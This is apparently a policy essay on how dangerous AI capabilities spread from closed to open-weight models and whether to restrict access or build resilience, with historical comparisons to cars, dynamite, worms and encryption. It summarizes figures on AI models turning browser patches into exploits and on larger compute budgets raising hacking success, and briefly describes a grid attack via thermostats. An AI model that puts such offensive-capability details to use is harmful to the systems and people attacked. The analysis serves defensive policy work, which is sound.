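All these counts begin when a closed model becomes known or available, but Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company builds a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight equivalent appears in September, the published lag is five months even though the company has had the capability for eight.

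If the company reports its test results in January, defenders have a buffer of eight months, three months longer than if it keeps them secret and no one outside forecasts the capability independently. However, secrecy may also delay the open-weight version, because rivals can't see the model early and learn from its answers. It is therefore best for adaptation if the company announces a capability early and releases it late.

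### From open weights to cheap and private use

Once a model's weights are public, anyone who can rent the right computers can use its capabilities. The largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than a gaming graphics card has. Renting computers leaves payment records and gives the hosting company some chance to notice abuse. Those checks disappear once an equally capable model can run on a home computer.

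Models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding listed in *Open-weight models*, an index of Epoch AI's research. Scores that Epoch AI published in 2026 fit this. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 145 in February 2026, ten to twelve months after the best closed models passed that level. A compressed model of that size needs about 18 gigabytes of memory, which a high-end gaming card has. Small models may do worse on unfamiliar tasks than their public scores suggest, so the real delay could be longer.

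Price also determines how widely people use a capability. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take about 2.7 years (ln 1000 / ln 13).

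When programmers repair a flaw in the Firefox browser, they publish the corrected code before users receive the update, so an attacker can work out the flaw from the correction. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such corrections into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, the same exploit would cost $77 after one year, $6 after two and $1 after 2.7 years. At $1, attackers could try almost everybody instead of choosing only targets worth $1,000.

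Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest at first, by about 75-fold a year when a performance level is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slowed evenly between those points and then held steady, a thousandfold fall would still take 2.7 years, but the cost after one year would be down about 37-fold, rather than 13-fold as at the average rate. The steepest part of the fall therefore comes while defenders are still organizing a response.

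Other estimates are lower or vary by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the annual fall in cost at between 5-fold and 10-fold, with better algorithms accounting for about 3-fold. This implies three to 4.3 years for a thousandfold fall. It also cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold annual fall on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on another, which would imply 2.2 and 5.9 years. The cost of a cyberattack need not fall at the same rate as the cost of answering exam questions, and in the British tests it fell faster. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for the closed model it matched, which was released five months earlier.

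These figures concern the cost of using a model, not training one. A person who downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for the training. Training costs determine how many developers could produce such a model, and they may not fall at the same rate. Low prices also do not always mean unrestricted access. Roodman and Bye's most striking example is a 725-fold fall in price in under 18 months between two OpenAI models, but customers of both still depended on a company that can refuse a request or close an account.

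### What can end a buffer early

The average time a capability takes to spread is a poor guide to the worst case, because several events can end the buffer with little or no warning. Theft is the most abrupt. A thief who copies a model's weights has the capability that day, without the safeguards that the company runs on its own servers. The buffer ends only for the thief, who might be a foreign intelligence service, unless the thief posts the weights online, which ends it for everyone. The company may not notice the theft for months, so defenders could keep planning for a buffer that has already ended.

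Distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one, is slower but harder to see. A rival can start as soon as it can buy access, and its queries may look like those of any heavy customer. It does not need to rediscover how the stronger model reached its abilities, so it can spend much less on research. Limited release makes distillation harder, which is another reason a period of restricted access may lengthen the buffer by more than the period itself. Once the model is on general sale, outside observers cannot tell how far a rival has got.

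Advances in small models can let people run a capability privately sooner, even if the most capable models do not improve. If a new training method lets a 35-billion-parameter model do what used to take a trillion parameters, a single release can move a capability from rented servers to home computers. A defense that relies on hosting companies to spot abuse would then lose much of its value, even though the gap between the best open and closed models had not changed.

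Toner singles out a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Software that lets a model run programs, keep notes and check its own work can do this, and so can a larger computing budget. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures the effect of a larger budget. GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model from OpenAI, succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When testers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), that figure rose to 10.5 hours. The length of task that leading models can manage had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the gain from the larger budget equaled about ten months of progress.

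The gain may be somewhat inflated, because rerunning only the failures gives the model a second chance to solve those tasks by luck. Even half the gain would nearly equal the 5.7 months by which the same study found that the open-weight GLM-5 trailed the closed frontier. If open-weight models respond in the same way, testers using a small budget could conclude that a dangerous capability is still some way off when people can already download a model that has it. Testers can reduce this risk by retesting old open-weight models with larger budgets and new tools. But if they found a dangerous capability, it would be too late to withdraw the model, and defenses would already need to be in place.

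## Restricting access or preparing for its loss

Because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, some researchers want governments to stop the most dangerous capabilities from spreading. This strategy, called nonproliferation, relies on controlling chips, model weights or access. Critics reply that such controls cannot last and that governments should prepare for their failure. The right choice may depend on the kind of attack.

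### The case for keeping capabilities scarce

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest argument for nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect great powers to restrain one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They consider terrorists less predictable, so they argue that governments have to limit what terrorists can do.

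In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Despite its limited expertise, the cult killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. With AI's help, a similar group might design a pathogen, find the materials and work out how to spread it. Pathogens copy themselves, so a small release could become a pandemic before scientists found a treatment.

Attackers have a different advantage against power grids and water systems, whose operators can leave known flaws open for years or decades. Some of these systems have to run without interruption, and others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business or on equipment that works only with an old version. Defenders have to close every flaw because an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack that makes digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing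 power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

If even one catastrophe is too many, the number of people with access matters a great deal. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. With 100 people, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. With 10,000 it is nearly 100%, and defenses would have to stop 99 of every 100 otherwise successful attacks to bring it back to about 10%. But if the chance per person is one in ten million, even 10,000 people create a risk of only 0.1% a year. The argument for restricting access therefore depends on how many people would try to cause a catastrophe and how much AI would help them succeed, and there is little evidence about how attackers use AI.

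Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and limit it if it favors attackers and could cause catastrophic harm. They consider the choice debatable when the technology favors attackers but the harm stays local, as is probably true of most fraud.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

Their plan has three parts. The first, compute security, means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers would need a license that names the chips and the buyer, buyers would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. The chips could also help enforce the rules. A chip can work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by measuring how long signals take to reach known landmarks, and it could shut down if it left the permitted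 country. It could also stop working unless its maker regularly renewed its authorization.

Information security protects model weights and research secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but they consider stopping a superpower's spies implausible. Trying to stop them could take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about publication than espionage because publication gives everyone the weights, so they propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

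The third part, AI security, covers safeguards on models that the public can use. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check who their customers are. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after verification. Governments would test the safeguards but would not require developers to have a license, because good practice changes too quickly for regulators to specify. Instead, the law would presume developers partly responsible if someone used their system to cause major harm.

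Some of these layers can fail together. Refusals, filters and customer checks all depend on the developer controlling the model, so publishing its weights can defeat all of them. Chip controls would remain, but a terrorist who wants only to run a finished model needs far fewer chips than a company training one. The plan therefore depends heavily on the ban on publishing weights, which would have to bind the Chinese companies that now publish the strongest open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to cooperate out of self-interest, as the Soviet Union did on nuclear materials. That is possible, but Chinese companies give weights away to win customers, which the Soviet Union did not do with uranium.

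### Why a fixed level of ability is hard to contain

Toner wrote her case against permanent nonproliferation partly in reply to this plan. She asks readers to imagine that a small nuclear weapon required less uranium and less enrichment every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive and less effective.

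AI resembles this imaginary world because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability keeps falling. Export controls on chips can reduce the number of organizations able to build a cluster of several hundred thousand, but they cannot stop someone from running eight in a basement. They are therefore much better suited to limiting access to frontier capabilities than to a fixed level of capability. Toner similarly doubts that chips that report their location would stop terrorists, but thinks they might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement about their most advanced systems.

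One reply is that the frontier is still what matters, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner accepts that this can work to some extent in some cases. Defenders may use a newer model to find the flaws that attackers would exploit with an older one, but somebody still has to install the repairs, and an organization such as a hospital has to use the better model to benefit from it.

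In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, whose effects on society will take decades to unfold. They argue that controls on models can fail because a model can't tell whether a request is dangerous. A criminal who sends phishing emails might ask one model to summarize a person's public profile and another to write a friendly message. Neither request is harmful alone, and only the criminal's own software combines them. Filters and secure browsers can act on the resulting email whichever model wrote it.

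Critics of nonproliferation also consider it brittle. If safety depends on only a few companies holding a capability, a leak or a cheaper training method can defeat the whole policy, and the damage will be worse if people have neglected other defenses. Concentration also leaves thousands of products built on one model with the same flaws, just as computers running Microsoft Windows shared the flaws that let worms spread in the 2000s.

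A government determined to preserve such a policy would have to keep extending it. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan expected restrictions to spread from chips to open-weight models, then to paid access to closed models, and perhaps to what researchers may publish. They asked supporters to say in advance where they would stop. Hendrycks and colleagues give a partial answer, since they reject licensing and would ban open weights only for models above a dangerous threshold. They do not explain what governments should do once training such a model becomes cheap.

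Kapoor and Narayanan support some restrictions on access. To prevent biological attacks, they want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments to track dangerous materials. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and a cheaper AI model does not by itself make the first three easier to obtain. Much of the disagreement about biological attacks is therefore about which of these requirements to control.

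### Whether chips resemble uranium

Both sides of this debate invoke nuclear weapons. According to Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby has called for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. AI resembles nuclear weapons mainly in its supply chain. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out, a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium and an advanced model requires specialized chips, and few countries control either. The United States and China held more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. But nuclear inspectors can separate civil programs from military ones, while civil and military AI are less sharply divided.

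Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). AI has many more uses, so controls on it would affect much more of the economy. It also lacks an ingredient that suppliers can reliably withhold. Smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips into China, better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and anyone can copy a finished model. Horowitz and Kahn think export controls only delay rivals, because the controls give them a reason to develop substitutes.

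Horowitz and Kahn also argue that nuclear weapons have a binary value, because even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This is persuasive for competition between states but less so for terrorism. A group that wants to make one particular pathogen may care only whether a model can get it past the last obstacle. Better models would add little after that, so the value of AI to such a group would be close to binary.

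The nuclear record is also weaker evidence for controls than it appears. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that only nine states have nuclear weapons mainly because most governments judged that the drawbacks of building a bomb outweighed the benefits. International rules made building one harder, but a determined country could often get past them with time and luck. Demand for AI is different because companies and governments want capable models for ordinary work. The Hoover Institution lists this demand as one of three limits on any international restraint, along with the difficulty of verifying compliance and each country's interest in going ahead.

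### The case for extraordinary measures

The journalist Derek Thompson admires *AI as Normal Technology* but doubts its conclusions about danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he traces many disputes over AI policy to disagreement about whether AI is "normal". Earlier technologies also caused bubbles, job losses and periods of poor safety before regulators caught up. But he writes that cars did not turn themselves into fighter jets, while AI may soon help build its successors. New AI abilities can also surprise developers. Kapoor and Narayanan quote his conclusion that an abnormal technology compels the government to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous.

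They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it acts on predicted harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. A law requiring companies to test their models before release would have fewer of these features than an emergency order banning a model for harm it might cause.

Thompson's point about surprise supports preparation as well as restriction. If developers cannot predict what a model will be able to do, tests before release will miss some dangers, and a rule based on those tests will let some dangerous models through. General defenses, such as backups that work whatever caused the failure, are therefore more valuable. Surprise is also a reason to delay a release that nobody can reverse, since testers can use the extra months to look for abilities they missed.

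The two sides may disagree more about the speed of progress than about principles. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to begin a cycle of improving itself within 2 to 10 years. Such progress could create several new dangers before society had adapted to one. Toner agrees that adaptation might then fail, and she does not extend her argument to an AI takeover. Kapoor and Narayanan also recognize that some measures they favor, including open releases and competition among developers, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

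### What a month of delay is worth

How long a restriction should last depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Take again the hospitals that need D months to protect themselves and have a buffer of B months. If attacks would cost h dollars a month with every hospital unprotected, extending the buffer by a short time saves, per month of delay:

h × (D − B) / D

The fraction is the share of hospitals still unprotected when the buffer ends. With D at 12 months, B at four months and h at $30 million, two-thirds are unprotected, and extending the buffer by one month saves about $19 million. Each further month saves less because more hospitals are already protected. If withholding the model costs legitimate users $10 million a month, the delay is worth extending until a third of the hospitals remain unprotected, which happens when the buffer reaches eight months.

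The calculation assumes that the hospitals use the delay to prepare. If they don't, or if their technicians need the withheld model to find the flaws, an extra month only postpones the losses. Without preparation, only a permanent restriction would prevent the harm. Restrictions can even leave defenders worse off. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if developers make models useless for finding software flaws, defenders lose the tool while determined attackers train their own.

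The formula suits harm that grows with the number of unprotected targets, such as extortion of hospitals, but not a pandemic, where one attack could cause most of the damage. In that case, a long delay might be justified despite serious drawbacks, provided that the restriction can hold and vaccine factories or protective equipment will be ready when it ends.

### When growth on both sides favors defenders

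Better AI can change who wins a conflict even if it strengthens attackers and defenders equally. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, growing investment by both sides favored attackers when investment was low and defenders once it was high enough.

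An example with invented numbers shows why this can happen in software. A program has 20 flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them separately, and each side has the same chance, p, of finding any particular flaw. Defenders immediately repair what they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they found and the defenders missed. The expected number is:

20 × p × (1 − p)

If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers have 1.8 to use on average. If better tools raise the share to 50%, they have 5. At 90% they are back to 1.8, and at 99% they have 0.2, because the defenders have found almost everything. There is still an 18% chance that at least one usable flaw remains at 99%, which could be too high for a system where one break-in is catastrophic.

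This advantage disappears if defenders find flaws without repairing them. If they repair only half of what they find, the formula becomes 20 × p × (1 − p/2), and attackers have 1.9 usable flaws when each side finds 10%, 7.5 at 50% and 9.9 at 90%. Attackers therefore keep gaining as tools improve. In this model, defenders gain from further progress only if they repair more than half of the flaws they find. Browsers that update themselves easily meet this condition, but old water-treatment systems may not.

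This helps reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. Kapoor and Narayanan say that automated tools for finding flaws tend to help defenders, while Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI often favors attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence comes largely from well-maintained software, where automated tools that are free to everyone have for years been better at finding flaws than any unaided human. Hendrycks and colleagues are thinking of infrastructure that operators seldom update, and they agree that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser can be more resilient. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

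The pattern can fail in other ways. Programmers may add new flaws faster than defenders remove the old ones, or a small utility may not use the tools that its attackers use. In biology, the supply of possible attacks may never run out, because a vaccine against one pathogen may not work against another, and the disease spreads while a new vaccine is being made. Even where defenders eventually win, society has to get through the period when attackers are ahead. In the early years of the internet, for example, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

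### Temporary restriction

The positions are closest on temporary restriction. Toner, who favors short delays, reports that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan call American chip controls a modest intervention and accept that limiting access may help in the short run. They also think voluntary testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time.

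Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a temporary restriction on access. Nguyen reports in *Scaling Intelligence* that, by the time of the release, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. A temporary restriction does not require worldwide control over chips, and it can succeed even though rivals catch up within months, if defenders fix enough flaws in that time.

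Restricting access also has costs. In *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, warns that gated releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, and could draw money and political attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. A government could reduce the second risk by setting an end date and naming the work that defenders must finish by then. Without either, a short delay can easily turn into the indefinite policy that Toner opposes.

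The remaining disagreement is greatest over biology. Hendrycks and colleagues would ban the release of a model with expert-level virology skills for as long as the danger lasts, whereas Toner would treat such a release as the deadline for building defenses. Her approach would leave people exposed if the defenses were not ready in time. The ban would leave them just as exposed, and perhaps less prepared, if another country published an equivalent model. Governments can hedge by delaying release while preparing for the delay to fail.

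### Whether resilience lets developers off

Politicians who do not want to regulate AI companies could use resilience as an excuse. Kapoor and Narayanan say one advantage of resilience is that it "does not impose costs on AI companies," which gives this worry some basis. A company facing new safety rules would prefer a resilience measure such as a government program to train hospital technicians.

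But a serious resilience program also needs rules for developers. Defenders can't use an adaptation buffer if they don't know it has begun, and developers usually have the earliest evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan's own list of resilience measures includes transparency requirements, mandatory reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could constrain companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also favor a broad range of defenses, including making models behave as intended. The objection therefore succeeds against resilience as a replacement for regulation but not as an addition to it, and the suspicion is deserved when a government cites resilience while requiring no disclosure from developers.

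Another objection is that resilience makes the public pay for risks that companies create. This is partly true. If a developer releases a model that can break into old hospital software, the hospital pays to replace the software, and the cost eventually falls on patients or taxpayers. Kapoor and Narayanan see the moral appeal of burdening the companies responsible, but they also object that restrictions burden toolmakers instead of the criminals who misuse the tools. That argument is less convincing when the toolmaker profits from a release and could have delayed it cheaply.

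Restrictions also burden the public. Researchers lose access to useful models, and small businesses may pay more because fewer companies compete. Many resilience measures would be worth funding even without AI, since ransomware and natural epidemics already threaten hospitals. Charging AI developers for decades of neglected maintenance would be hard to justify.

Only the hospital can replace its software, but a law could make developers contribute to the cost, just as British banks now refund many fraud victims. The liability rule that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would shift some of the cost to developers and give them a reason to improve their safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan caution that the cause of a harm is often unclear and that the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful development. It would also be difficult to collect damages from a foreign company that had published its weights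 for free, so the public would still have to pay for defenses against models whose makers are beyond the reach of its courts.

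## How societies adapted to earlier dangerous technologies

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan base their case for resilience partly on history. They argue that societies coped with computer worms and the spread of strong encryption without permanently limiting who could use the technology, though they accept that dynamite bombings left governments with more surveillance power. Cars also belong in the comparison. They have killed far more people than terrorist bombs or computer worms, and the record of deaths goes back more than a century.

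### Motor cars

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2025) lists 8,000 vehicles and 36 deaths in 1900, and 26.7 million vehicles and 31,204 deaths in 1930. Deaths per 100 million miles driven peaked at 45.33 in 1909. The rate had fallen to 5.50 by 1966, when Congress passed the first comprehensive vehicle safety law, and to 1.26 by 2023. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates 1.10 for 2025.

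Driving in the US was becoming safer per mile long before the 1966 federal law regulating cars. Deaths per mile fell about eightfold in the 57 years before the law and about fourfold in the 57 years after it. The earliest rates are rough, since the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 1923 as the first year for which anyone estimated mileage. But even counting only from 1923, the rate fell about 3% a year up to 1966 and 2.6% a year afterwards.

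Deaths per mile driven in the United States fell between 1909 and 1966, but annual road deaths rose from 1,174 to 50,894 because Americans drove 357 times as far. Nearly 1.5 million people died on American roads between 1900 and 1965. From 1966 to 2023, mileage grew only 3.5-fold and annual deaths fell by 20%. Total harm can rise for half a century while harm per use falls, if use grows fast enough. So when an AI company reports that a smaller share of its users' requests are harmful, the total number of harmful requests may still be growing.

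Pedestrians did much of the early adapting to cars. *Fighting Traffic* (Norton, 2008) describes how city people in the 1910s and early 1920s saw cars as intruders in streets that belonged to walkers, streetcars and children at play. Car clubs, dealers and manufacturers campaigned to change that view, and by 1930 most people agreed that streets were mainly for motor traffic and that a person crossing in the wrong place was a "jaywalker". Norton concludes that the car lost its reputation for killing people mainly because its backers got others to accept part of the blame, and much less because deaths fell. A society can adapt to a technology by shifting the burden onto the people it endangers, and death counts do not capture losses such as pedestrians' use of the street.

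Rules for drivers came slowly. Missouri first required a license in 1903 but did not test drivers until 1952, according to *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997). Every state required an examination only from 1959 (FHWA, *Driver Licensing*). Manufacturers faced even less pressure. Canis (2020) recounts in *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a briefing for Congress, that for decades most standards came from a professional association, the Society of Automotive Engineers, and that states borrowed its recommendations on brakes, headlamps and windshield wipers.

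Congress finally acted because the trend in road deaths reversed. Annual deaths rose by 40% between 1961 and 1966, and the rate per mile rose too. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* blamed the design of the cars, and a National Academy of Sciences report documented the toll of accidental injuries. Both houses passed the 1966 law unanimously.

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that federal vehicle safety standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019 alone. The agency is judging its own rules, but even if its estimate is right, much of the improvement had other causes. Adding 40,000 deaths to the actual toll for 2019 gives about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, still less than half the 1966 rate. Better roads and stricter driving laws must account for some of the difference.

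Even effective safety devices took decades to come into wide use. Canis reports that seat belts account for more than half of the lives that an earlier federal study credited safety technology with saving. Carmakers introduced them in the late 1960s, but seat belt use was only about 11% in 1981, according to *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a history by the CDC, the US public health agency. The first state law requiring people to wear them came in 1984, and use reached 68% by 1997. Electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, became standard on one make in 1998, but only 22% of vehicles on the road had it in 2012 because old cars stay in use for years.

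Seat belts and stability control are changes to the product, and their nearest equivalent in AI is a safeguard that the developer builds into a model. The record of car standards therefore supports rules for developers at least as much as it supports adaptation. It is also more relevant to accidents than to misuse, because drivers want their brakes to work, while criminals have good reason to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

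### Dynamite

Dynamite was invented in the 1860s for mining. Britain regulated its production and sale through the Explosives Act of 1875, which Colonel Vivian Majendie helped draft, according to The Conversation. The act did not prevent Irish republicans known as Fenians from bombing public buildings, barracks and London's underground railway between 1881 and 1885. Their organization was in the United States, where British law did not apply.

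Dynamite was commercially useful, and demand for it also spread the danger. According to History News Network, attacks appeared where dynamite production had spread, and they repeatedly surprised the authorities, whose own experts had neither made nor expected such weapons.

Governments responded within a few years, mostly with restriction and policing. *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009) lists laws against the criminal use of explosives in Britain (1883), Germany (1884), Austria (1885) and Belgium (1886). London's police created the Special Branch to investigate political violence, which later stopped several anarchist bombings. After an Italian anarchist killed the Empress of Austria in Switzerland in 1898, European governments met in Rome. Their formal agreement had mixed results, but police officials used two secret meetings there to arrange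 a wider exchange of information.

Jensen counts at least 160 people killed and about 500 injured by anarchists outside Russia between 1880 and 1914, including in attacks with guns and daggers. Motor vehicles killed more people than that in the United States in 1904 alone, when the country had only about 55,000 vehicles. In Russia, by one estimate Jensen cites, terrorists killed or wounded 17,000 people between 1901 and 1916, most of them victims of anarchists. The violence rose sharply during the revolution of 1905, when central authority temporarily collapsed. Russians had much the same weapons as other Europeans, so the condition of the state probably mattered more than access to explosives.

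Where attacks declined, Jensen mainly credits economic, social and political change. Careful police intelligence also helped, but heavy-handed repression made matters worse. Britain had the world's largest organized labor movement by 1900, and some anarchists who saw it at work turned from bombs to unions. Dynamite therefore became less dangerous partly because fewer people wanted to use it as a weapon, a change that licensing explosives could not have brought about.

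In *Roundtable XII-14*, Law, Avant and colleagues (2021) review a book by the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin and debate its implications for newer technologies. Cronin contrasts "closed" technologies that states control, such as nuclear weapons, with "open" ones such as dynamite, and wants democracies to regulate the open ones more thoroughly. Deborah Avant objects that low cost, ease of use and many applications make a technology useful as well as dangerous, so a clumsy rule could block the benefits. She adds that new technology also helps states do harm, and that more state control would not remove this danger.

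### Networked computers

In November 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the early internet and overloaded many machines. Within weeks the US government funded an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate warnings and repairs, and prosecutors later won a conviction against Morris.

Worm outbreaks continued despite the response teams. Between 2001 and 2004, Code Red, Slammer, Blaster and Sasser each spread through a flaw in Microsoft software. Microsoft had already released fixes, but too many owners had not installed them. In August 2004, sixteen years after the Morris worm, Microsoft issued an update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default to block unrequested connections and pushed users to turn on automatic updates.

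Kapoor and Narayanan put the damage from worms in the billions of dollars. The defenses they credit include better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, and payments to people who report flaws. None of these limited who could own a computer or connect it to the internet, so this is the clearest case of adaptation among the four. Kapoor and Narayanan still think it plausible that earlier government action on security would have spared businesses and individuals some of the harm.

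### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government had a near-monopoly on the best methods until academics published their own in the 1970s, including the widely used RSA algorithm in 1978. Officials feared that police would be unable to read criminals' messages. They restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies sold weaker versions abroad, and they proposed that products include a hidden way for the government to read encrypted data. They also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the RSA code on T-shirts to show that the government was restricting the export of a few lines of text.

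Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid most of the export controls on encryption. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and exported products with weak encryption left law-abiding customers less secure. Model weights are also information that people can copy, so controls on them could run into similar problems. But police never got a general way to counter criminals' use of encryption. Society mostly accepted that limit on policing, and the crimes that encryption hid are hard to count.

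Encryption is also an unusually favorable precedent because its main use is to protect people. A model that helps design a pathogen has a different balance of protective and harmful uses. The RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) advises caution about copying the governance of encryption for AI that is both accessible and very risky, and suggests genetic engineering as a better precedent.

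### What brought the defenses about

The table sets the cases side by side.

| | Cars (US) | Dynamite | Networked computers | Strong encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 8,000 to 26.7 million vehicles in 30 years | Under 20 years from invention to bombing campaigns | From a research network to homes in under 20 years | Published in the 1970s, in everyday commerce by the 1990s |
| Delay before the main defense | About 60 years to federal vehicle standards | About two years to Britain's 1883 law, longer for police cooperation | 16 years to firewalls on by default | No general defense |
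| Harm meanwhile | Nearly 1.5 million deaths | At least 160 deaths outside Russia, thousands in Russia | Billions of dollars | Unknown |
| What forced change | Rising deaths and public criticism | Bombings and assassinations | Repeated worms | Commerce and the courts |
| Main approach | Product standards, roads, driving laws | Restriction and policing | Adaptation | Restriction, then acceptance |

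How quickly governments responded depended little on how many people died. Sudden, deliberate attacks led to new laws or institutions within weeks or a few years, while road deaths, spread over thousands of towns, continued for six decades before the federal government set standards. AI-enabled fraud looks more like road deaths, and it may prompt less legislation than one dramatic attack on a power station even if its total cost is far higher.

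Having experts in place before the shock also helped. The engineers' society had been writing standards for six decades when Congress acted, and Majendie had helped to found explosives forensics in Britain. William Haddon, the physician who first headed the new American road safety agency, treated crashes as a public health problem. He divided each crash into the periods before, during and after the impact, and looked in each period for causes in the person, the vehicle and the road. This method shifted attention from blaming drivers to padding steering wheels and moving utility poles.

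Liability works when people can trace a harm to its source. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards, and the government can order a recall if they don't. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the platforms cause and regulators have been slow to act. Much AI misuse will be similarly hard to trace, since the victim of a phishing message seldom learns which model wrote it.

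Recalls also show that a legal duty to fix defective products can still leave many of them unrepaired. Owners had repairs done on only 67% of the vehicles that carmakers recalled between 2010 and 2014, according to Canis. Nearly 16 million potentially defective Takata airbags were still in cars in 2020, five years after the recall order.

Insurers can use claims records to identify and reward safer products. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports growing evidence that newer vehicle technology reduces claims. But these records build up only after a product is widely used, so insurance is better at spreading proven safety measures than at identifying new ones early.

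Safer defaults avoid much of this delay because they do not depend on each person acting. A seat belt protects only people who fasten it. By Canis's account, seat belts went from saving about 800 lives a year to about 6,000 once many states let police fine people for not wearing them, with no new invention. A firewall that is on by default protects people without fines or new habits.

### How far the lessons reach AI

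All four cases come from societies that survived. If a technology had destroyed the society that used it, no historians there would have survived to record the failure, so the absence of such failures from the record does not show whether the danger was small or large. The sample is also very small. If each dangerous new technology had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of four good outcomes in a row would still be about 66% (0.9^4).

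Writers also bias the record of adaptation when they choose examples that ended well. The record looks worse when it includes tsarist Russia or social media. The evidence on delays in adapting is more reliable, because the dates in each case don't depend on who chose it. If anything, leaving out societies that adapted too late makes the usual delay look shorter than it was.

The delays are the most worrying part of the comparison. Society could tolerate a sixteen-year wait for firewalls because worms, though disruptive, left most of it working. The best open-weight AI models are now only months behind the best closed ones. The dangers of earlier technologies also changed little while people learned to manage them. Cars became faster, but they kept killing people in the same few ways, so guardrails stayed useful for decades. AI capabilities can change within a year, and they keep getting cheaper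 to use. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) concludes that AI governance must work at "software speed". None of the four cases came close to that, except perhaps automatic updates.

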